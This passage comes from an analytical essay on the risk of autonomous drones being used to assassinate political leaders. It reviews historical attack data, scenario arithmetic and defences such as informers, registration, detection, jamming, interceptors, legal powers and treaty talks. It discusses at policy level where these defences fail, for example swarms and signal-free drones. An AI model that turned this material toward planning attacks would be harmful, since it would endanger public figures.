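But nine years after the film, nobody outside an army is known to have launched a large attack with autonomous drones. Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would carry out more drone attacks, and that these would be larger and more autonomous, but doubted that they would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. That has been a good forecast so far. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that most drones in Ukraine were still under remote control, and that he expected true swarms, in which thousands of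 drones cooperate, to take decades.

Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky expects faster change, warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Forecasters on Metaculus give a 75 percent chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035, according to Founders Pledge. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether there would be an autonomous assassination by 2025, resolved "no". That is little reason to dismiss the new forecast, but it suggests that this kind of weapon can be technically possible for years before anyone uses it on a chosen person.

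Defenses have also adapted, as Scharre said they would, but so have attackers. Drones that trail an optical fiber are immune to radio jamming, and Ukrainians have tested a machine that cuts the fibers. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) adds in its subtitle that every countermeasure is beatable too. A long contest may leave soldiers on both sides about where they started, but a leader who holds office while attackers are ahead is in more danger during that time, even if defenses later catch up.

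### Would safer attacks bring more attempts?

Between 1992 and 1997, the Secret Service and the National Institute of Justice studied would-be assassins. Robert Fein, a forensic psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil of the Secret Service led the study. Their *Assassination in the United States* (1999) covers 83 people, everyone they could find who had attacked a prominent American since 1949 or come close to it. The Department of Justice's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1997) gives 1996 as the last year covered.

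According to Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*, fewer than a quarter of them developed escape plans, and more than a third wished or expected to die. If both shares refer to all 83 people, at most 20 had escape plans and at least 28 wished or expected to die. The two groups could overlap, and some people may have hoped to escape without making a plan.

Most of these attackers would therefore have gained little from a weapon that let them escape. Some wanted the police to kill them, and some wanted a special relationship with the target, which a drone from miles away would not give them. Notoriety was another motive, and an anonymous attack brings none. The evidence on this motive has since shifted. Molly Amman of the FBI and a colleague studied 58 people who attacked American public figures between 1995 and 2015, and Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*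 reports that a desire for fame was virtually absent among them. Such attackers might lose less by staying anonymous.

The bigger weakness is that both studies covered only people who attacked or came close. Someone who wanted to kill a governor but was deterred by the fear of prison appears in neither. If a weapon that is safer for the attacker leads to more attempts, most of the additional ones would come from people like this.

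Suppose a quarter of serious attempts on national leaders come from people who care about escaping, and that a weapon that is safer for the attacker would influence only them. At the 2004 rate of 1.2 serious attempts per 100 leader-years, they account for 0.3 and everyone else for 0.9. To triple the total, their attempts would have to rise ninefold, from 0.3 to 2.7. That is a large increase, and the American study puts their share below a quarter, which would make the required rise even larger. But it can't be ruled out, because nobody knows how many people the fear of capture deters.

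The study is also a poor guide to organized attackers. Fewer than a tenth of the Americans who acted alone were involved with militant or radical groups at the time. Governments and armed groups generally want their people back, and they fear retaliation more than an individual does. Jones and Olken suspected that remote triggering made bombs more popular even though bombs seldom killed their targets. The drone attacks on al-Kadhimi and al-Burhan, which nobody has admitted to, suggest that deniability also appeals to some governments or armed groups. I expect the first increase in attempts to come from states and militias. A surge of attempts by civilians who had been too afraid to act seems much less likely.

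### Three scenarios

The scenarios apply the formula for annual risk to these possibilities. They start from 1.2 serious attempts per 100 leader-years and a lethality of 25 percent, roughly where Jones and Olken's count ended in 2004. They illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Serious attempts per 100 leader-years | Lethality | Annual risk | Average deaths per decade among 190 leaders |
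|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 25% | 0.3% | 6 |
| Lethality doubles | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6% | 11 |
| Attempts triple | 3.6 | 25% | 0.9% | 17 |
| Attempts triple, at the lethality of past bombs | 3.6 | 7% | 0.25% | 5 |

Lethality, the share of attempts that kill the target, would double if drones got past guards who can stop a gunman. It has stayed near 25 percent for more than a century despite great improvements in firearms, so a doubling would be a sharp break with the past. It can rise at most fourfold, to 100 percent, but the number of attempts has no such limit.

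In the last scenario, there would be about 68 serious attempts in a decade instead of 23, but slightly fewer leaders would die. This assumes that every attacker would use a drone instead of a more lethal gun. If the old attacks continued at 25 percent lethality and the extra ones were drone attacks at 7 percent, the annual risk would rise to about 0.47 percent. The same question arose with dynamite, and nobody has been able to establish whether the bombers would otherwise have used revolvers.

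The formula also treats attempts as separate events. One person with many drones could attack a president, a vice president and a cabinet on the same day, and the average risk would be a poor measure of the damage to the government. So far only states have killed several leaders at once in this way, as the United States and Israel did in Iran with their air forces.

### Why history may mislead

Past defenses worked best when plotters were numerous, close to the target and easy to catch. Informers needed a group to join, bodyguards needed an attacker within reach, and courts needed a prisoner. An autonomous drone could weaken all three conditions at once, because its sender could work alone, stay far away and leave before anyone started looking. The pistol and dynamite each weakened some of these conditions, but never all three. If drones do, past trends of steady lethality and fewer attempts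 may be a poor guide to the twenty-first century, because killing a leader in the twentieth century usually required getting near him.

An attack begins long before the launch. Someone has to buy equipment, learn to use it and test it, and many people talk about their plans. Fein and Vossekuil, quoted in Good Authority, concluded that every attack or near-attack followed an "understandable, and often discernible, process of thinking and action". None of the 83 people they studied sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand, so the signs were in what they bought, whom they followed and what they told friends. The alleged plot against the White House fight night began to unravel when a mother noticed her son's gun purchases. For large attacks, Russell argues that intelligence agencies can watch for anyone who stockpiles parts or sets up an assembly line.

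Most would-be assassins are also less capable than the argument assumes. Schneier (2006), in *Assassins Don't Do Movie Plots, Either*, quotes Fein and Vossekuil's remark that the reality of assassination is "much more mundane, more banal" than on the screen. A person who struggles to plan an attack with a pistol will probably struggle more with a drone. That difficulty would shrink if autonomous functions became as easy to use as a phone, as we would expect from Cronin's theory of open technologies.

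The reply is strong for groups and for anyone who needs many drones. It is weaker for a patient individual who needs only one, because buying a single hobby drone looks ordinary. Investigators also judged what was "discernible" afterward, when they knew whose life to examine. The FBI had a file on Oswald before he killed Kennedy but did not see him as a threat to the president.

Balthasar Gérard planned for years to kill William of Orange, and nobody who knew of his plan gave him away before he did it. But he used a pistol, so he had to stand in front of his victim, and the guards caught him the same day. If he had used an autonomous drone, there might have been fewer chances to stop him, and after a miss he could have gone home and tried again.

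## Which defences carry over to autonomous drones?

An assassin who uses an autonomous drone against a leader still has to plan the attack, obtain a drone and a weapon for it, and launch the drone. Governments can intervene at each of these steps, mostly with measures similar to those they used against assassins with pistols and dynamite.

| Defence | Earlier counterpart | Does autonomy weaken it? |
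|---|---|---|
| Tips, informers, watching purchases | Informers among the anarchists | Somewhat, if plots need fewer people |
| Registration and limits built into drones | Bans on wheellock pistols | Little, since it mostly affects law-abiding owners anyway |
| Permits for explosives | Dynamite laws of the 1880s | No |
| Jamming the control link | None | Almost completely |
| Interceptors and shelter | Bodyguards and armored cars | Little against one drone, more against many |
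| International rules | Rome and St. Petersburg agreements | Somewhat, if senders are harder to trace |

### Finding the plot before the launch

Police have the best record with the oldest method. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a series of drone plots in *The ungoverned sky*. In these five, police made arrests before a drone reached its target:

| Date | Country | What police alleged or found |
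|---|---|---|
| 2011 | United States | A plan to fly three drones with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol |
| 2024 | United States | A teenager's plan to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix |
| 2024 | United States | A plan to destroy an electric power station in Nashville |
| October 2025 | Belgium | A jihadist plan to attack elected officials |
| November 2025 | Australia | Seven people with 20 kilograms of explosive material and an explosive device mounted on a drone |

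Only the Belgian plot was aimed at politicians, reportedly including the prime minister, Bart De Wever. The alleged plot against the White House fight night, which a mother's call to the police exposed, would be a second if the allegation is true. Drone-detection equipment had no known part in stopping either plot.

The police record of stopping plots looks better than it is, because police announce the plots they stop and some of the plotters might never have managed an attack. The same is true of the plots the Italian police stopped before 1914, but in both periods arrests came from people talking. Police should still be able to catch plotters this way when the weapon is autonomous, as long as more than one person knows about the plot.

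Using informers and undercover agents still risks encouraging the crime. In the 2011 case, undercover FBI employees gave Rezwan Ferdaus explosives, most of them fake, and then arrested him. A court sentenced him to 17 years. Prosecutors said the plan was his own, but nobody knows whether he could have found explosives without the FBI. This operation was much safer than one in 1902, when the Italian police lost track of an informer, who then used their money to buy a revolver. The main drawback of such operations is that we can't tell how many attacks they prevent.

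Watching purchases is harder to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people a year buy drones and ten of them are planning an attack, though ten is probably far too high for most countries. A screening program that flagged nine of the ten plotters and only one in a thousand of the other buyers would list about 1,009 people, about 1,000 of whom were not planning an attack. Police would have to investigate all of them. The FBI's much-expanded list of 1964 had the same problem with far fewer names.

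A narrower search intrudes on fewer people. European Union rules restrict the sale of some chemicals that can be used in explosives, and shops must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Few people have a reason to buy these chemicals in quantity, so a report of such a purchase is stronger evidence of a planned attack than a record of a drone sale. Police can also wait for a warning about a particular person before looking at private messages. In the White House case, agents read the group chat after the family called, so they did not need to monitor everyone's chats to find it.

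### Registration and no-fly limits

Drone registration is more like car licensing than the old pistol bans. The United States requires owners to register most drones over 250 grams, and since 2024 it has enforced a remote identification rule, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio. The European Union and Britain have similar rules.

These rules are useful against careless people. In the opening days of the 2026 World Cup, authorities detected unauthorized drones at every match, confiscated some and fined other operators, according to Charles Werner, a retired fire chief who advises public agencies on drones (quoted in McNabb 2026, *From “Predictable Surprise” to Policy Priority*). Remote identification lets police find an ordinary hobbyist quickly, so a drone that sends no signal near a protected event stands out. The Lowy Institute makes the same argument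 for requiring such features everywhere.

But an assassin need not register anything. Remote identification was already compulsory in 2024, when people reported about 350 drone intrusions over some 100 American military installations. Investigators worked for weeks and could not identify the operators. Some of the reports may have been mistaken, since people often take aircraft for drones, but this is still a poor result given that the military had armed guards at these sites and strong reasons to find the operators.

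Makers can also program drones not to fly in certain places, which is called geofencing. The Chinese company DJI has about 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market, so it could restrict most consumer drones with a software update, whereas Maximilian I had to deal with gunsmiths in many cities when he banned wheellocks in 1517. In November 2025, however, DJI announced that it would drop its hard limits worldwide and rely on warnings to the pilot. Companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards that governments depend on, and technically skilled owners could disable the limits anyway.

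American policy may have made this harder. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred sales of new products in the United States from DJI, which the government regards as a security risk because it is Chinese. The ban will probably spread American buyers across more makers, each of which would have to adopt the same limits.

### Can states control drones as they controlled dynamite?

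A permit system for drones would reject hardly anyone unless it also rejected many innocent people. Farmers, surveyors, film crews, police and teenagers all buy drones, and almost any of these buyers can give a good reason for needing one. Dynamite had few lawful uses outside mining and construction, so a German official in 1884 could ask an applicant why he needed it and expect an answer he could check.

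The parts are even harder to control, because motors, batteries, cameras and small computers go into thousands of other products. Even the strictest rules have achieved little against Russia. The United States forbids exports of these small computers to Russia, but Ukrainian investigators still found them in the drones used in Zaporizhzhia. An individual in a country without such restrictions can order one. Export bans do raise prices and cause delays, which could matter more to a small group than to an army.

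The Lowy Institute recommends that governments pay particular attention to 3D printing, which makes parts cheaply and requires little skill. It considers autonomous navigation a higher barrier, because that takes programming ability, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test. I think this barrier is falling, because AI systems now write a great deal of software. Police have found 3D printers in several drone plots, but most owners use them harmlessly, so controlling printers would be difficult for the same reason as controlling drones.

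Explosives are the part of a drone attack that states can control best. Prosecutors still use Britain's 1883 law against possessing explosives without a lawful purpose. It lets the police act before an attack, however the bomber plans to deliver the explosive. Police in Australia also made their seven arrests when the suspects had the material but had not yet used it.

Where explosives are hard to get, it is harder to assassinate someone with a drone but no harder with a gun. This may help explain why three of the four small-drone attacks on national leaders took place in Iraq, Sudan and Israel, where armed groups had military munitions. Controls on explosives will therefore protect leaders least in countries at war. As with dynamite, some people who can't get explosives may use a gun instead.

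### Safeguards in targeting software

Many consumer drones can already follow a person, usually to film a cyclist or skier. Makers could program them to follow only people who have agreed to it, or to stop following anyone near a protected event. Companies that sell face-recognition software could vet their customers, and AI companies can refuse to help write weapons software, which several already forbid in their terms of use.

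Pistols and bombs had no comparable safeguards, so history provides little evidence about how well these would work. The nearest precedent is geofencing, and DJI's retreat from it is not encouraging. Software is easier to copy than dynamite, and anyone can keep an old version that lacks the safeguards. A safeguard in the most popular products would not stop a government or a skilled programmer.

Keeping shops from selling drones that can find a person in a crowd might still stop less capable people, and most would-be assassins of the past were not very capable. If such drones were cheap and common, a plotter would not need a skilled friend or much patience. The restriction would burden lawful buyers much less than a permit system, because hardly any of them need that function.

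### Detecting a drone

Once a drone is in the air, the leader depends on a protective service, which must first detect the drone by radar, radio signals, cameras or sound. No single kind of sensor detects every drone, so guards combine several, and each costs money to buy, maintain and monitor.

The 2024 attack in Butler shows that having counter-drone equipment is not enough. FedScoop reports that, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Thomas Crooks flew his drone for more than eight minutes while Secret Service staff were trying to repair their counter-drone system. They never detected the drone or found where he was standing. Fortune (2026), citing GAO's audit, reports that the drone flew over the crowd for 11 minutes and helped him find a clear shot. This was an ordinary piloted drone, and a working system might have led agents to him before he fired.

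The Secret Service had earlier warnings about drones. In 2015 a drone made contact with Barack Obama's motorcade, and another later flew about 200 feet above a rally for Bernie Sanders, then a presidential candidate. The agency kept its policy unchanged after these incidents and did not record why. Since Butler it has expanded its counter-drone work and now takes counter-drone equipment on presidential trips, according to Straight Arrow's *The Secret Service has a new problem*. In the same article, the agency's deputy director, Matt Quinn, said that a serious drone threat in the United States was "a matter of time".

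An autonomous drone is harder to detect because it may send no radio signal, as in Zaporizhzhia. Radar and cameras can work without a signal, but they have to distinguish a small drone from a bird. Finding the drone also no longer leads guards to a nearby pilot they could arrest during the attack.

### Jamming, interceptors and shelter

Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It has worked well in Ukraine and causes little damage on the ground, which makes it attractive near crowds. But it does little against a drone that needs no link, so protective services that bought jammers for piloted drones will need another defence as autonomous ones spread. Jamming satellite navigation, which the homeland security department has evaluated, could still disturb some autonomous drones, but it also affects aircraft and phones in the area.

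Secret Service director Sean Curran told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was for the first time considering "kinetic solutions", which hit or destroy the drone, according to Nextgov's *Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says* (2026). The agency has also placed a counter-drone system in South Florida, where Trump has his Mar-a-Lago resort, with help from the Defense Department. In November the Department of Homeland Security tested several devices on the Choctaw Nation's reservation, focusing on physical interception, according to Brest's *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options* (2026).

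An interceptor works whether or not a drone has a pilot. It is also more dangerous to bystanders, because the drone, its explosives or the interceptor may fall on them. Soldiers accept that risk at the front, but it is much harder to accept at a rally of 20,000 people.

The record from attacks on leaders is short. Defenders shot down four of the six drones sent at the homes of Mustafa al-Kadhimi in Iraq and Benjamin Netanyahu in Israel, though Israel has unusually good air defenses. If each drone has the same chance of being stopped and the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is that figure multiplied by itself once for every further drone:

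| Chance of stopping each drone | Chance of stopping one | All of three | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A defence that is good enough against one drone can therefore fail against ten, and it would do worse than the table shows if it could handle only a few drones at a time. A drone that gets through does not necessarily kill the leader, as Netanyahu's case shows. In October 2026 the Secret Service's deputy director called drone swarms a "huge problem" that the agency had not solved, according to CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*.

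Shelter is a simpler defence, because a solid roof protects against a small drone whatever software it runs, and nobody has to notice the drone in time. Guards learned the value of a roof from Kennedy's assassination in Dallas, after which presidents gave up open cars. Trump has used this argument for the new White House ballroom, which he says will have a rooftop base for drones that defend the complex. The Secret Service already has such a base next door, according to ABC News' *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* (2026).

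Leaders could also hold fewer events outdoors, which would probably reduce their risk more than any device, but they rarely accept such limits. After the Butler shooting, the Secret Service urged Trump's campaign to avoid large outdoor rallies, but he resumed them within weeks, behind protective glass. He also attended the White House fight night in the open air, days after the FBI had learned of a plot against it. A president can reach voters through television, but a city council candidate has to meet them in person. An incumbent who can stay indoors also has an advantage over a challenger who has to campaign outside.

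### Who may disable a drone?

Jamming a drone or shooting it down is a crime for most people. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can carry a prison sentence, and private use of a jammer is illegal too. The countries with the most to protect have given the power to a limited set of officials:

| Place | Who may disable a drone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Secret Service, FBI, armed forces and some other federal agencies, and since December 2025 trained state and local police | Only for certain people, places and events, and police must train first |
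| Britain | Police and other public bodies with official authorization, and the armed forces around their own sites | Private use of jammers is illegal |
| European Union | Whoever each member state chooses, usually police or soldiers | No common power across the Union |

The American change came through the SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress attached to the annual defense bill. Until then, city police who saw a drone over a mayor's speech could look for the pilot but usually could not interfere with the drone. McNabb writes that the law widened the powers of local police more than any before it, but officers must first take a two-week FBI course in Huntsville, Alabama, which then had room for 16 to 20 students at a time.

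Back-to-back classes all year would produce about 520 graduates. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so training one officer from each would take some 35 years. McNabb's site has since reported that the FBI plans to triple the capacity, but the training would still take more than eleven years. The homeland security department is looking for ways to help pay for the center, according to FedScoop's *DHS looks to put funds toward FBI’s counter-drone training center*. Not every small-town force needs a trained officer, but this is a slow start. Representative Eric Burlison has proposed pilot programs to let thousands of agencies use approved equipment sooner.

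There are good reasons to be careful with powers to bring down or ban drones. An officer who brings down the wrong drone may injure someone or destroy a news crew's camera. Powers meant to protect politicians could also easily shield them from scrutiny. In October 2025 the aviation authorities banned most civilian drone flights around Chicago for nearly two weeks, at the homeland security department's request, while immigration agents were working there. Officials cited safety, but the ban also kept journalists from filming the operation from the air.

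After drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport in December 2018, Britain passed the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, which lets the police search people for drones and order pilots to land them. In 2025 the government announced that soldiers would be able to shoot down drones threatening military bases.

In the European Union, common rules cover the design and registration of drones, but each country decides who may stop one. Germany has been changing its aviation security law so that soldiers can act against drones over important sites at home, and it has drafted new powers for the police. Using soldiers within the country has been a sensitive constitutional subject there since the Nazi period. The Union's plan for a shared "drone wall" has stalled for lack of coordination and political support, according to the Lowy Institute. The wall was designed for drones coming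 from Russia, so it might do nothing about one launched from a park in Brussels.

A leader who travels depends on the host country's law and equipment. GAO found that the Secret Service and the State Department's protective division share the work of guarding American officials abroad under an agreement they last updated in 1991. At that time, they did not need to decide who would deal with a drone.

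### What the Secret Service is spending

No published figure isolates the Secret Service's spending on drones in 2026. These are the closest:

| Amount | Date | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over $100 million | 18 months to April 2026 | Updating the agency's technology | Spending under way |
| $150 million | May 2026 | Technology against drones, other airspace intrusions and biological threats | Proposed |
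| $351.6 million | June 2026 | "White House Security Measures" | Released to the agency |
| $100 million | Fiscal year 2027 | Protective countermeasures, including those against drones | Requested |

Curran gave the first and last figures at the April hearing. The first works out to about $67 million a year, around 2 percent of the agency's budget, and covers all kinds of technology. The Washington Times (2026) lists the $150 million as part of a larger package that included $175 million for training and another $175 million for security around the people the agency protects. Some Republican senators wanted more detail before they agreed.

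The White House budget office released the $351.6 million on June 12. Roll Call's *Secret Service disbursements raise questions on ballroom funding* (2026) reports doubts about how much of the money would go toward Trump's ballroom. A thick roof defends against drones, so even a full account of the ballroom's cost might not show how much of it was for security.

The four amounts cover different years and may overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. But even the smallest is far more than a city could spend to protect its mayor.

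### People without guards

The Secret Service protects a small group of people, including the president, the vice president, their families, visiting heads of state and major presidential candidates, and leads security at a few national events. The Washington Examiner's *‘Biggest dilemma’ in homeland counter drone strategy* counts any public event, airport, military site or piece of infrastructure as a possible drone target. Each counter-drone system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, so governments can defend a stadium for an afternoon but not thousands of homes for years.

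A wealthy person can hire bodyguards and buy equipment that detects drones, but in most countries the guards are not allowed to jam drones or shoot at them. A journalist or judge facing a credible threat must persuade the police to come, and outside large cities the police may have no officer trained to stop drones. Interceptors will therefore do little to protect such people in the next few years.

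Mayors and state legislators could gain more from measures that don't require equipment near the target. After a gunman went to the home of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, in 2020 and killed her son, Congress passed a law that lets federal judges have their home addresses removed from websites. Mayors and state legislators mostly lack that protection. It would not help someone whose address is already known, but it makes people harder to find whatever weapon the attacker has, and it costs almost nothing compared with guards.

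Police can also warn people who are being targeted. In Britain they have a duty to act on a real and immediate threat to someone's life, which often means telling the person. The warning lets people move house or change their routines, though it also leaves them with the burden of avoiding a crime that somebody else is planning.

Dissidents in exile have the most to fear from governments. In July 2022 New York police stopped a man for running a stop sign and arrested him after finding a loaded rifle in his car. He had been watching the Brooklyn home of Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist. A jury later convicted two men of organizing the plot on Iran's behalf. The hired gunman had to come to her street and wait, which gave the police a chance to catch him. A drone launched from elsewhere might not have given them that chance, so exiles like Alinejad could lose more from autonomous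 drones than presidents do. The FBI had already moved her between safe houses because of an earlier plot, and that precaution would work just as well against a drone.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft text from 2024 on. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

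On September 5, 2026, 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). ThePrint reports that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that choose and attack targets themselves. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the Assembly cannot bind its members.

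The decisive meeting ran from November 16 to the early hours of November 21. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, but it did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty and postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

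| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Opposed to starting binding negotiations | United States, Russia, Israel and, according to the funding group Lex International, India |
| Leading the push for a binding protocol | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
| In favor of a binding instrument or open to one | 98 states in all, by a campaign group's count |

Russia and the United States argue existing laws of war are sufficient, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty reply that those laws were written for human decisions. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said of a binding protocol that "at least it remains a possibility".

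The American and Russian argument has some force for assassination, because killing a foreign president in peacetime is already illegal and a new treaty would not make it more illegal. But a treaty could forbid states to make or hold the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, and also obliges its members to punish private citizens who possess chemical weapons, much as the British law of 1883 did with explosives.

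The UN and the Red Cross want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict (Jurist, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). A ban on the first kind would do more to protect leaders and dissidents. If armies did not buy drones that target people, companies would have less reason to perfect them, and fewer would reach armed groups. But the countries that oppose a binding treaty include major producers, and two of them, the United States and Israel, killed Khamenei. A treaty without the opposing countries would resemble the St. Petersburg Protocol, which the countries with the largest anarchist communities never signed.

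### Tracing the sender

Police cooperation requires less of governments than a treaty does. The agreements of 1898 and 1904 changed few laws, but they got police officers writing to one another directly. Such contact would help investigators of drone attacks more than a declaration of principle would, because the seller, the sender and the victim may be in three different countries. An investigator with a drone's serial number would need a quick answer from a foreign shop or factory.

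Tracing suppliers has worked for other weapons. British investigators traced the Fenians' dynamite to an American maker in the 1880s, and researchers have since traced parts of Islamic State's and Houthi drones through suppliers in several countries. The researchers could often identify the shop or distributor, but identifying the person who used the part was much harder. Governments could make users easier to identify by requiring sellers of the most capable drones and computers to keep records of buyers. Police would consult the records only after an attack or a specific warning, which would intrude less on buyers than screening every sale.

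Tracing might deter people who want to escape, the group most likely to find drones attractive. Even an inconclusive trace is useful, because police who can narrow a list of buyers from a million to fifty can then find the attacker by ordinary means, such as interviews and phone records.

Police and extradition cooperation fails when a government is behind the attack. An Italian court refused to hand over the organizers of King Alexander's 1934 murder because Italy had been helping them, and Interpol still stays out of political cases. If Russian military intelligence sent the explosive drone found at Leipzig airport, no request to the Russian police will produce the culprits. Germany and its allies can publish what they know, expel diplomats or impose sanctions. Those penalties require evidence that persuades other governments, so the laboratories that examine wreckage may matter more than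 the wording of an extradition treaty.
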